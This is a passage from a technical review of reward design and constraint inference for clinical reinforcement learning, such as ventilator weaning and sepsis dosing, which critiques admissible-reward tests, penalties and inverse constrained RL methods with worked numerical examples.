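Extra features add little to the running time. In an earlier version of the paper, *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) reported that each round took about 42 seconds with three features and 43 with 100, although the extra features were random noise.

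The average may not be admissible itself. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the half-spaces from one round describe only part of the admissible set, so the weights from that round may fail a later test. Huang and colleagues proved that their own search approaches the best worst-case score as the number of rounds grows, but their proof doesn't cover a search for the nearest reward. Its guarantee is also weak after only a few rounds. With 20 rounds and three features, it guarantees accuracy only to within about 26 points, with 90 percent probability. Prasad and colleagues used 20 rounds in one experiment, while Huang and colleagues ran 5,000 on their grid.

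To fix this, the designer should run the accept-or-reject test on the averaged weights after the search. This takes one more round of training. Prasad and colleagues don't report doing this.

### Approximate solvers and convexity

Averaging is safe only if the admissible set is convex, and an imperfect solver can make the set of rewards that pass the test non-convex. Suppose ε is 1, the expert scores 10, and the best policy scores 11.5 under each of two rewards and under their average. None of the three rewards is consistent, because the expert falls short of the best policy by more than ε. A solver that can fall up to one point short of the best might find policies scoring 10.9 under each of the two rewards and 11.4 under their average. The test would then accept both rewards and reject their average.

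Huang and colleagues call a test that behaves like this a "weird separation oracle". They prove that if the solver comes within η of the best score, the test never rejects a consistent reward and never accepts one under which the expert falls more than ε + η short of the best score.

Prasad and colleagues rely on the second part of this result to claim that their approximate test still accepts every admissible reward. However, Huang and colleagues' solver can only underestimate the best score, while importance weighting can also overestimate it. When it does, the test may reject a consistent reward. No one knows η for a policy trained on hospital records either, so a designer can't calculate how many bad rewards the test might accept.

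The evaluability condition has a deeper problem, because the rewards that satisfy it may not form a convex set even with a perfect solver. The paper's proof treats the condition as linear in w, but μ and μ_lb belong to whichever policy is optimal for w, so they change as w changes. Suppose doctors often prescribe drug A or drug B but rarely both:

| Policy | Feature expectations | Lower limits |
|---|---|---|
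| Drug A | (10, 1) | (9, 0.5) |
| Drug B | (1, 10) | (0.5, 9) |
| Both drugs | (7, 7) | (2, 2) |

With weights of (1, 0), drug A is best and the lower limit is 90 percent of the estimate. With (0, 1), the same holds for drug B. With (0.5, 0.5), prescribing both drugs is best, but the lower limit is only 2/7 (29 percent) of the estimate. At Δe = 0.4, the test accepts the first two rewards and rejects their average. The half-space it returns is w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0, which excludes both accepted rewards, so a search that uses this boundary can discard admissible rewards.

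### Results in simulation

Prasad and colleagues first tested the two conditions on a two-dimensional map. The agent moves in steps of random length, and its reward weights the two coordinates equally and increases toward the top-right corner. The data were 1,000 trajectories from a competent policy that sometimes moved left by mistake.

At Δc = 17, the consistency condition accepted about half of the candidate weights. At Δc = 3, it accepted only the true weights, as did the evaluability condition at Δe = 0.1. At looser settings, the evaluability condition favoured rewards for moving left over rewards for moving down. Both directions are wrong, but the records contained many leftward moves and few downward ones. Because frequent mistakes are easier to evaluate than rare ones, this condition gives little protection against practitioners' bad habits.

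Prasad and colleagues used three further tasks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum must swing its tip above a line. The third task simulates HIV treatment with two drugs, which a doctor can give separately, together or not at all. To imitate a demanding designer, the researchers tightened the thresholds until exactly three weightings passed in each task, which put Δc at 1.1 or 1.2 and Δe just under 0.3.

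| Task | Features | Weightings that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | position, velocity, goal reached | (0, 0.2, 0.8), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), (0.4, −0.4, 0.2) |
| Acrobot | cosine of first link's angle, its angular velocity, goal reached | (−0.2, 0, 0.8), (−0.8, −0.2, 0), (−0.2, −0.2, 0.6) |
| HIV | viral count, immune cells, drugs given | (0, 0.4, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (−0.2, 0.4, −0.4) |

Most of these weightings put a positive weight on the goal, or on immune cells in the HIV task, but one Acrobot weighting gives the goal no weight. Prasad and colleagues suggest that some of the odder weightings work as reward shaping. The negative weight on velocity in Mountain Car, for example, would encourage the car to reverse first, which it has to do anyway. But a plain weight on velocity is not a true shaping term, so it can change the optimal policy. Even a true shaping term preserves the right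 behaviour only if the underlying reward is already right, as Xu and colleagues point out.

In the HIV task, the three weightings differ in whether giving drugs raises or lowers the reward, so a designer who didn't already know which is correct couldn't learn it from this test.

The HIV simulator was also the main test of the search. Prasad and colleagues started with weights of equal size and a plausible sign for each feature, (−0.33, 0.33, −0.33). After 20 rounds at Δc = 2 and Δe = 0.8, the average was (−0.11, 0.57, −0.32). The paper prints the true weights as (−0.1, 0.5, 0.4), but the last should probably be −0.4, because the true reward penalises drugs and the paper's discussion treats a negative weight on drugs as a penalty. With −0.4, the search reduced the distance to the true weights from 0.29 to 0.11; with the printed 0.4, the distance fell only from 0.79 to 0.72.

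When the initial reward counted only immune cells, the search produced the weights (−0.14, 0.83, −0.04). The search added penalties for the virus and the drugs, but the drug penalty was only a tenth of its probable true size.

These tasks favoured the method. The records in the HIV task came from a policy trained on the true reward, with some randomness added, so staying close to past performance meant staying close to the right answer. This is not guaranteed with hospital records.

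### The ventilator reward

In the ventilator study, Prasad and colleagues trained on 3,000 admissions, kept the other 3,883 for testing, and ran the search from four starting points. The weights below are for duration, reintubation and abnormal vital signs, in that order.

| Initial weights | Final weights | Effective sample size before | Effective sample size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) | 8 | 14 |
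| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.07, 0.77, 0.16) | 304 | 352 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.15, −0.21, 0.66) | 32 | 37 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (0.24, 0.51, 0.25) | 16 | 33 |

The effective sample size rose in every row, and the duration-only reward gained penalties for reintubation and abnormal vital signs, which a clinician would probably want. But an effective sample size of 14 is still less than half a percent of the test admissions. The figures also come from stays cut to about 20 hourly steps, and longer stays would normally give smaller effective sample sizes. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether a rise from 32 to 37 is due to chance.

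Before interpreting the weights, a reader has to correct the formula for the duration feature. The paper prints it as

−min(0, tanh 0.1(D − 48)) while the patient is on the ventilator

where D is the number of hours on the ventilator so far. At 24 hours this gives +0.98, and at 72 hours it gives 0. As printed, then, the feature rewards ventilation during the first two days and ignores it afterwards. The text describes a penalty for ventilation beyond 48 hours, which requires max in place of min. With max, the feature is 0 at 24 hours and −0.98 at 72. The vital-signs feature has a similar slip, since it counts a reading as abnormal if it is below the minimum or below the maximum. The second comparison should be "above the maximum", as in the 2017 reward from which Prasad and colleagues adapted their model. The 2019 preprint contains both errors. They are probably only misprints, but the formulas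 can't rule out the same mistakes in the code.

With the formulas corrected, some of the final weights look alarming. All three features are negative, so a negative weight turns a penalty into a bonus. The reward in the third row gives 0.21 points for each hour off the ventilator before a reintubation. A search for admissible rewards produced this one, even though no clinician would knowingly approve such a bonus.

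The first row has a less obvious fault. The penalty for an hour off the ventilator is at most 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28 points, even if the patient is heading for reintubation and every vital sign is abnormal. The penalty for an hour on the ventilator is 0.72 × tanh 0.1(D − 48), which passes 0.28 when D reaches about 52. A policy that maximised this reward would therefore extubate every patient by about the 52nd hour, however ill. The search added the missing penalties but made them too small to protect the patients who need them most. The weights in the last row avoid this, because the penalty for an hour on the ventilator never exceeds 0.24, while the penalty for a bad hour off it can reach 0.76.

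Prasad and colleagues also plotted all the weights that passed at Δc = 1.8 and Δe = 0.4. Most included a large negative weight on duration, which rewards long ventilation. They interpret this as a sign of the doctors' known tendency to wait too long to end it. That seems right, and it means the designer is judging rewards against the habit they hoped to correct.

The preprint gives quite different results for what appears to be the same experiment, with the same numbers of admissions, the same discount factor and the same length of trajectory:

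| Initial weights | Preprint, before and after | 2020 version, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2.0, 13.3 | 8, 14 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 24.6, 32.7 | 304, 352 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 113.1, 119.1 | 32, 37 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 79.9, 95.6 | 16, 33 |

The search raised the effective sample size every time in both versions. But one of the "before" figures differs between versions by a factor of 12, even though these figures don't depend on the search or its thresholds. Prasad and colleagues also printed a different formula for the importance weights in the preprint, which may or may not explain the gap. The size of any single figure is therefore not very reliable.

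### Close in value, far apart in action

The consistency condition compares scores, and two policies can have similar scores while treating most patients differently. Suppose doctors extubate 10 of 100 borderline ventilator patients today and make the other 90 wait. With a reward of −1 per ventilator-day, extubating scores −1.2 and waiting scores −1.4, so past practice averages −1.38. A policy trained on this reward extubates all 100 and scores −1.2.

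The ratio works only with positive values, so Prasad and colleagues add a constant. They give its value for the map, 14 per step, but not for the ventilator study. The choice can decide the result. With Δc = 1.1, the ratio has to be at least 0.91:

| Constant added to the total | Past practice | Policy | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.40 | reject |
| 5 | 3.62 | 3.80 | 0.95 | accept |
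| 14 | 12.62 | 12.80 | 0.99 | accept |

This reward passes with any constant above about 3.2, and almost any reward would pass with a large enough constant. The absolute difference that Huang and colleagues used avoids this weakness because it is 0.18 points whatever the constant. A designer who prefers the ratio should fix the constant before running the test and report it.

With a constant of 5, the test accepts a reward whose policy disagrees with the doctors for 90 of the 100 patients. The scores are close because the faulty reward makes the two choices look almost equally good, and a missing penalty can reverse decisions that close.

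With the missing penalty of 10 per reintubation added, the best policy makes every patient wait and scores −2.4, while past practice averages −2.58. The gap is again 0.18 points. This reward also passes once its weights are rescaled to add up to 1, so the designer can't use the consistency condition to determine which of the two rewards is incomplete.

The evaluability condition does separate the faulty reward from the corrected one, but only because waiting was common. With a constant of 5 and δ = 0.05, and without the last term of the Bernstein inequality, the lower limit for the policy that always extubates is 8 percent of its estimated value, because only 10 patients received that treatment. For the policy that always waits, it is 91 percent. At Δe = 0.4, the test therefore rejects the faulty reward and accepts the corrected one. If the doctors had extubated 90 of the 100 patients, the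 faulty reward's lower limit would be 83 percent, so it would pass and the corrected reward would fail.

The evaluability condition can miss a policy that breaks a rule no doctor broke. If no doctor ever extubated at night and the policy always does, every importance weight is zero. The estimated value is then zero with no variation, so the condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0 and is satisfied. The upper consistency limit, which is redundant when the solver is exact, catches the problem because past practice has a positive score and the policy's estimate is zero.

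This safeguard depends on when the code adds the constant. In the paper's notation the constant is an extra feature, so it is multiplied by the importance weights like the other features and vanishes when they are zero. If a programmer adds the constant after the weighting, the policy's estimate becomes 5 with no uncertainty. The reward can then pass at Δc = 1.8 even though no patient data support it. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* warns of a related failure in sepsis, where a policy that withholds treatment gets a misleadingly high estimate.

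### Stated limits and later work

Prasad and colleagues describe their method as one step among several, since a designer still has to define the states and identify confounders. They note that doctors differ in skill and may pursue different goals, so comparing a policy with the average doctor could limit how good the policy is. They suggest giving more weight to better doctors. They also consider feature expectations a crude summary of behaviour and call for better measures of similarity.

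More important for omitted constraints, the search changes only the weights on features that the designer has already listed. It could add a reintubation penalty to the duration-only reward because reintubation was one of the three features, but it could not have added a rule about the hour of the day. Listing a feature for breaking that rule, with zero weight, would not help much if the doctors never broke it. The feature would be zero in every record, so only the search's random noise would change its weight. The worst-case approach of Huang and colleagues handles that case better because it assumes the worst about a feature that the expert never encountered.

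Some later clinical studies restrict the policy without changing the reward. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* makes recommendations only where similar patients appear to have received several reasonable treatments. With three different rewards, it obtained effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The data and decisions differ from those in the ventilator study, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them is large enough to suggest that limiting when a policy makes recommendations can improve evaluation more than adjusting reward weights does. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* also restricts the policy, combining batch-constrained Q-learning with a pessimistic model.

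In a later paper, *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care* (2022), Prasad, Mandyam and colleagues studied when to give patients potassium, magnesium and phosphate. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to estimate the reward weights implied by past decisions about potassium and magnesium. They then compared these with the weights they had chosen, which put more emphasis on the cost of treatment.

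The resulting policy recommended potassium 62 percent less often than doctors had given it, and magnesium 64 percent less often. There was a good argument that the doctors were wrong, because 73 percent of potassium doses and 88 percent of magnesium doses had gone to patients whose levels were already normal or high. A strict consistency test might have pushed the reward back towards that habit. Comparing the two sets of weights shows the designer how far the new priorities differ from the old ones and leaves the decision to people who know the medicine.

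Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, define admissibility by actions instead of scores. The designer lists the permitted actions in each state, then changes the reward as little as possible so that every nearly optimal policy takes only those actions and still performs well on the original reward. This avoids the problem of policies that score alike but act differently, but it is much harder to compute. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even finding a roughly minimal change is NP-hard, so a fast method that works in every case is unlikely to exist, and they propose a local search that gives approximate answers. Their method also needs a model of how actions change the state, and someone has to know the rule against extubating at night before the list can reflect it.

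## Adding the missing constraint

When a reviewer has good reason to think the reward omits something, the designer must add it. Moving to the nearest admissible reward only changes the weights on features the designer already listed, so it can't add a new rule. The designer can instead subtract a penalty for breaking the rule, impose a limit on the policy, or, if nobody can state the rule exactly, try to infer it from the records.

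### What a penalty can buy

A penalty, like the 30 points in Festor and colleagues' sepsis study, sets a price, and the policy pays it whenever the gain is large enough. Suppose a unit never extubates patients with more than a 30 percent chance of reintubation. The designer tries to express this as a penalty of 10 per reintubation, on top of −1 per ventilator-day, and each reintubation again adds four ventilator-days. One patient has a 50 percent chance of reintubation today and a 20 percent chance after five more days on the ventilator:

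- extubate now: −0.5 × (4 + 10) = −7
- wait five days: −5 − 0.2 × (4 + 10) = −7.8

The policy extubates, although the risk is far above the unit's limit. A penalty above about 12.7 would reverse this decision, but if the same improvement took ten days, the penalty would have to exceed 29.

Zhao therefore advises against expressing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards. A very large penalty also distorts other decisions. With a penalty of 1,000 per reintubation, the policy would keep a patient on the ventilator for another day to lower the risk of reintubation by 0.1 percentage points. This is less of a problem for actions the policy can always avoid, such as extubating at night, because the penalty works like a ban.

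A hard limit removes extubation from the program's options wherever the estimated risk exceeds 30 percent, however much ventilator time it would save. The limit is only as good as the risk estimate, and it has no exceptions unless the designer writes them. For example, a rule against extubating at night needs an exception for a blocked breathing tube, which has to come out at any hour.

### Limits on average cost

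A ceiling on expected cost is less strict than a ban. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way to solve such problems, which is to maximise

E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − κ)

where κ is the ceiling. The algorithm raises λ while the policy exceeds the ceiling and lowers it when there is room to spare. Since λ ends up as a price per unit of cost, a ceiling may look like a penalty that sets itself, but the two can produce different policies.

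Take the borderline ventilator patients, with a reward of −1 per ventilator-day. If the ceiling is 20 percent reintubated, the best policy extubates half of them today and makes the rest wait. No penalty reliably produces that policy:

| Penalty per reintubation | Optimal policy | Reintubations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | extubate everyone today | 30% |
| Exactly 1 | any mixture | 10 to 30% |
| Above 1 | make everyone wait | 10% |

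At a penalty of exactly 1, extubating half the patients is optimal, but so is extubating all of them, which breaks the ceiling. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, proved that an optimal policy can break the ceiling in this way under any reward inferred from an expert who obeys one. The expert's best policy may have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary reward always has an optimal policy that involves no random choice.

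They also proved that a penalty that works for one reward may not work for another. If a second hospital is short of ventilators and counts each ventilator-day as −2, the balancing penalty is 2. Using the first hospital's penalty of 1 would lead the second hospital to extubate everyone. The 20 percent ceiling works equally well for both hospitals.

A clinician might still object to the policy that meets the ceiling, because it chooses at random which of two identical patients to extubate. Setting the ceiling to the lowest possible cost, usually zero, makes it a hard limit.

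### One limit for every patient

A fixed limit can be too loose for one patient and too tight for another. Liu and colleagues give the example of the gap between merging cars, which can be small in slow, heavy traffic but has to be larger in bad weather or at speed. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) makes the same argument about drug doses for sepsis. Some patients may tolerate no vasopressor, while others need large doses.

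Fang and colleagues tried a fixed rule that added 1 to the cost whenever the vasopressor dose exceeded 1 microgram per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min) or fluids exceeded 2,000 millilitres in four hours. The resulting policy almost stopped giving vasopressors, with a maximum dose of 0.0011 µg/kg/min. They blame the rule, partly because it adds the same cost for 2,001 millilitres as for 3,000. But the rule doesn't penalise a dose of 0.2 µg/kg/min, so the drop in vasopressor doses probably had more to do with the training method.

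When clinicians know what the limit should depend on, the designer can write that into the rule, for example by allowing higher doses at lower blood pressures. If they can't say, the designer can infer the limit from records.

### Inferring a constraint from what experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts from the written reward and infers constraints that would explain why experts didn't collect more of it. If they could have scored higher by extubating patients at night but never did, a rule against doing so would explain the lost reward.

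Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that experts usually choose trajectories with high total reward but sometimes settle for less. If C is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ|C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C)

if ξ breaks no rule in C, and zero if it does. The number β measures how closely experts pursue the reward, from 0 for random behaviour upwards. Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR(ξ)) over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding a trajectory that no expert took makes Z(C) smaller, and every recorded trajectory becomes more probable.

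Suppose each of 20 patients could come off the ventilator at 2 a.m., at 10 a.m. or at 10 a.m. a day later. The reward is −1 per ventilator-day and β is 1:

| Extubation | Total reward | Expected share, no rule | Expected share, no extubation at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | −1.00 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 a.m. | −1.33 | 36% | 73% |
| 10 a.m. a day later | −2.33 | 13% | 27% |

If none of the 20 patients left the ventilator at night, the rule doubles the probability of each record, which makes the 20 records together more than a million times as probable.

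The same logic also favours forbidding everything that the records don't contain. If all 20 patients came off the ventilator at the first 10 a.m., also banning the later time would make the records a further 500 times as probable, even though nobody objects to waiting. Scobee and Sastry guard against this by adding one small constraint at a time, on a single state, action or feature. At each step they choose the constraint that removes the most expected behaviour, and they stop when the next one would barely improve the fit. Together, the constraints chosen this way remove at least 63 percent as much expected behaviour as the best set of the same size.

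In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, the method detected the obstacle but also marked three places where nothing stood in the way. In a simulated grid, false constraints were more common with fewer demonstrations or a looser stopping rule. The method also missed a real constraint against one diagonal move, because that move led away from the goal and nobody would have made it even if it were allowed.

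The requirement hardest to meet with hospital records is that no demonstration may break the rule. If doctors extubated one patient in 1,000 at night, a complete ban on night extubation would give that patient's record zero probability, so the method would reject the ban. The formula is also exact only when each action has one certain result. In medicine, it would treat a lucky recovery as the doctor's choice. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the calculation to uncertain results.

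### Learning the constraint with a neural network

Checking every state and action separately is impossible when measurements are continuous. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden states and actions with a neural network ζ that gives each step a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score ζ(τ) is the product over its steps, and it takes the place of the yes-or-no test in the likelihood. Per record, the log-likelihood is

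L = average of [βR(τ) + log ζ(τ)] over the expert records − log Z

where Z now sums exp(βR(τ))ζ(τ) over all trajectories. To improve the network, the algorithm needs the gradient of L, the direction in which to change the network's parameters. The reward term drops out because it doesn't depend on the network. Since ∇ζ = ζ∇log ζ, the gradient of log Z is an average of ∇log ζ in which each trajectory has weight exp(βR)ζ/Z. That weight is the trajectory's probability under the current constraint, so

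∇L = average of ∇log ζ over expert trajectories − average of ∇log ζ over trajectories from the current policy

Each update therefore makes the network allow more of what experts do and less of what the current policy does. The terms cancel where the policy and the experts behave alike. The algorithm alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and updating the constraint. An extra term penalizes constraints that forbid more than necessary.

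In one test, an agent earned points for driving onto golden tiles around a track. Without constraints it moved back and forth on one tile, but with the inferred constraint it drove round the track like the expert. In another test, simulated robots had to learn not to go beyond a certain point. An imitation method did as well as constraint inference with the original robots. But when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints to robots with different bodies or goals, the imitation method's constraint forbade so much that the new robots could hardly do their tasks. Reproducing the expert's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found the expert's rule.

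This procedure has to run the current policy after each round of training, and the early policies have few constraints. That is harmless in a simulator, but a hospital can't run such policies on patients. Anwar and colleagues left the problem of learning from records alone to future work.

### A constraint learned from sepsis records

Fang and colleagues took up that problem with the records of about 20,600 sepsis patients. Their reward penalises organ failure scores above 6 and any rise in the score, with no term for drug doses. As a baseline they used a policy trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a neural-network algorithm that can recommend any dose instead of choosing from fixed levels. It recommended large vasopressor doses and sudden changes far more often than doctors did:

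| Vasopressor, µg/kg/min | Doctors | DDPG policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% |
| Change above 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% |
| Change above 0.9 | 1.88% | 20.62% |

The rows for changes probably count something different from the rows for doses. A change above 0.75 needs a dose above 0.75 before or after it, and each such dose can belong to at most two changes. So 7.44 percent of doses could account for 21 percent of changes only if the sequences were about three steps long. The direction of the difference still agrees with the sudden jumps that Jia and colleagues found in their own sepsis policy.

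Fang and colleagues' method, the Constraint Transformer, has four stages:

1. It trains two models on the doctors' records. A policy model predicts the next doses from the patient's recent history and a target for total future reward. A world model predicts the next measurements and reward.
2. It gives the models real patients' starting states and an unusually high target reward, and they generate ten-step trajectories. These serve as examples of violations.
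3. It trains a cost function to give the generated trajectories high costs and the doctors' trajectories low ones. The function considers the whole history and can give extra weight to critical moments.
4. It trains a new policy with an offline algorithm that keeps the total cost below a ceiling.

The generated trajectories replace the policy that Anwar and colleagues ran in a simulator. They count as violations because the target reward was high, and no clinician has judged them dangerous. This labeling is weak because it could also mark a real improvement on the doctors' treatment as a violation.

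The cost function might also learn to recognise artificial records instead of dangerous treatment. Most generated measurements fell within valid ranges more than 99 percent of the time, but the values for sex and readmission were valid only 60 to 70 percent of the time. Raising the target reward from 1 to 50 hardly changed the final results, so the choice of target seems to matter little.

### How well it worked

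Patients with higher learned costs died more often. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the cost reflects the quality of decisions. But the cost also rose with organ failure and lactate, so it may largely measure how ill the patients were.

Their main measure of a policy has a similar weakness. They take equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, and rank them by the gap between the policy's dose and the doctor's. The score is the percentage of survivors in the half with the smallest gaps, so a random ranking would score 50% on average.

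| Algorithm and cost | Fluids | Vasopressors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 50.95 | 51.45 | 51.15 |
| Decision transformer, no cost | 56.50 | 62.45 | 58.90 |
| Decision transformer, fixed limits | 54.70 | 59.85 | 57.80 |
| Decision transformer, cost written by GPT-4 | 52.45 | 60.15 | 56.35 |
| Decision transformer, learned cost | 57.15 | 65.20 | 60.00 |

The paper reports an improvement of 8.85 points over DDPG. Switching to the constrained decision transformer, an algorithm that predicts actions from past sequences, contributed 7.75 of these points before any constraint was added. The learned cost contributed the other 1.10, which is less than the reported spread between training runs. The learned cost helped more with one other algorithm, VOCE, raising the combined score from 51.00 to 56.15. With a third algorithm, GPT-4's cost did better than the learned one.

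Even a large gain on this measure could mislead, for the same reason as the U-shaped mortality plots. Suppose 80 of 100 survivors and 50 of 100 patients who died received no vasopressor. A policy that never gives the drug matches all 130 exactly. A random 100 of those would include about 62 survivors, so the policy would score about 62 without having learned anything about treatment.

The learned constraint eliminated doses and dose changes above 0.75. The new policy's highest dose was 0.11 and its largest change was 0.10. Fang and colleagues say this is not overly conservative, but they give 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range, so the policy never exceeds the low end of that range, even for patients in severe shock.

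Another result contradicts the maximum dose of 0.11. The policy's typical error against the doctors' vasopressor doses was 1.13, the worst of the ten policies compared, which Fang and colleagues attribute to its caution. But a policy that gave no drugs had an error of only 0.32. If the policy's doses never exceed 0.11, its error can be at most 0.11 higher than that, or 0.43. The maximum dose and the error of 1.13 must therefore come from different policies, data or units.

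Off-policy evaluation was no clearer. For sepsis, the new policy ranked first by weighted importance sampling, at −3.51. It ranked last by a doubly robust estimator, which combines importance weights with a learned value model. By that estimator it scored −3.08, while the other policies scored between −0.14 and −1.55. In a second task, on ventilator settings, the new policy scored 0.86 by weighted importance sampling, but a policy that always chose the highest settings scored 1.01.

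### What waiting reveals

Even with perfect records, experts' behaviour often doesn't determine the size of a missing penalty. When doctors delay extubating the borderline ventilator patients, their decisions show only that the penalty for a reintubation should be more than one ventilator-day, on top of the four days it adds. A penalty of 2 fits those decisions as well as a penalty of 200.

The difference matters for other patients. If a day's wait lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points, waiting is worthwhile when the penalty exceeds 1/0.05 − 4 = 16. A policy trained with a penalty of 2 would extubate these patients at once, and one trained with 200 would make them wait.

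Records of varied patients narrow the range. If doctors wait when a day's delay lowers the risk by 10 points but extubate at once when it lowers the risk by 5, the penalty is between 6 and 16. But the same decisions also fit a fixed rule, such as waiting whenever a day's delay lowers the risk by at least 8 points.

Doctors' exceptions determine the size of the penalty only if β is known. If doctors make 90 percent of the borderline patients wait, the formula for experts' choices gives a penalty of about 12 with β = 1 and about 2 with β = 10. Nobody knows β for a group of doctors, so very consistent doctors with a mild dislike of reintubation look the same as less consistent doctors with a strong one.

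This approach assumes the written reward is correct apart from the missing limit. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour, so most methods assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. If the designer has also given ventilator time too much weight, the inferred constraint will reflect that error.

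Inferring the reward as well makes the problem harder. Without constraints, a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning can identify the reward except for shaping terms. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this is no longer possible when a constraint restricts the expert's behavior.

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) listed the components of a ventilator reward with clinicians' guidance and inferred only the seven weights from past decisions. Abbeel and Ng's method of matching feature expectations did not converge on a policy. Yu and colleagues attributed this to features that depended on length of stay and the number of intubations, which also reflect bed shortages and doctors' preferences. A Bayesian method worked better, and its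 weights suggested that doctors paid more attention to stable heart and breathing rates than to oxygenation.

### Habits and gaps in the records

An inferred constraint can also encode a bad habit as a rule. Doctors who wait too long to extubate pass up reward in the same way as doctors who are obeying a safety limit. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) suggests that, given poor demonstrations, its method would learn constraints that make them look optimal.

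Missing data can have the same effect. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two kinds of traveller crossing a grid, one preferring grass and the other rocks, and neither able to enter water. Their method recovered the ban on water from 20 unlabelled journeys, but it also banned several ordinary squares that neither kind of traveller had any reason to visit. A similar method could forbid a treatment that a hospital had never stocked.

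Differences between experts help because a rule followed by people with different aims is less likely to reflect preference. Lindner and colleagues use these differences without knowing anyone's reward. If several policies are safe on average, so is any mixture of them. Suppose one hospital averages six ventilator-days per patient with 10 percent reintubated, and another averages four days with 20 percent. Using each hospital's policy for half the patients gives an average of five days with 15 percent reintubated, and this mixed policy must also satisfy any limit on average cost that both hospitals respect.

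They prove that these mixtures are the only policies the demonstrations can show to be safe. For any policy outside the set, some constraint fits every demonstration but makes that policy unsafe. A policy with five days and 12 percent reintubated would be outside the set, although most clinicians would prefer it to the mixture. The proof doesn't assume that fewer reintubations are better, so someone has to supply that knowledge.

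*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) disputes a different assumption, that a designer can separate the task from its safety limits in advance. It proposes learning from people's preferences between behaviours, which reflect both. This method would suit doctors' judgements about whole hospital stays, but it would not produce a separate rule for a clinician to check.

### Learning from safe records alone

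Constraint inference needs examples of what to forbid, and experts rarely provide them. ICSDICE, an offline method from 2024, uses a second set of records from policies that may have broken the rules. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) generates the examples instead. Its method learns from expert records how actions change the state, then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and simulates the result. If the altered version scores higher than the expert's, counting the estimated value of the state it ends in, the method treats it as a violation.

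A short proof justifies this. If the expert's trajectory is the best that the constraints allow, any altered version that scores higher must break a constraint, because otherwise the expert's trajectory would not be the best. The method combines this with a mathematical condition for a constrained optimum, which is roughly that any small change that would raise the reward breaks a constraint.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. On five robot tasks, policies trained with the inferred constraints broke the true ones 35 to 97 percent less often than ICSDICE's policies did. The method used only 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE had another 200,000 from other policies. Rewards rose in two tasks and fell in the other three.

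Zhang and colleagues also tested an easier problem, in which the designer knows the form of the rule but not the number in it. From one expert trajectory, they estimated a boundary at −2.98, close to the true value of −3. In another task with the same true value, the estimate was −2.05. A designer faces this problem if they know that vasopressor doses should change gradually, but not how gradually.

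The proof is less reassuring when the experts are doctors. The written reward slightly favours extubating the borderline ventilator patients today, so if the doctors wait, the method marks earlier extubation as a violation. This is correct if the reward lacks a penalty for reintubation, but not if the doctors are too cautious. The algorithm builds in Prasad and colleagues' presumption that when experts depart from the written reward, the reward probably omits something. Errors in the simulated results can also create false constraints, because an action whose effects the model overestimates will seem better than the expert's choice. The inferred rule is therefore best treated as a suggestion for clinicians to confirm or reject.

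### Treating the written reward as evidence

The written reward is itself evidence about what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer picks a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is proportional to

exp(β w·μ̃)

where μ̃ holds the feature expectations of the policy that w̃ produces in those situations. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w. In their main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot crossing grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. Since the designer's situations contained no lava, the written reward is no evidence that lava is harmless, and a robot that plans cautiously goes around it.

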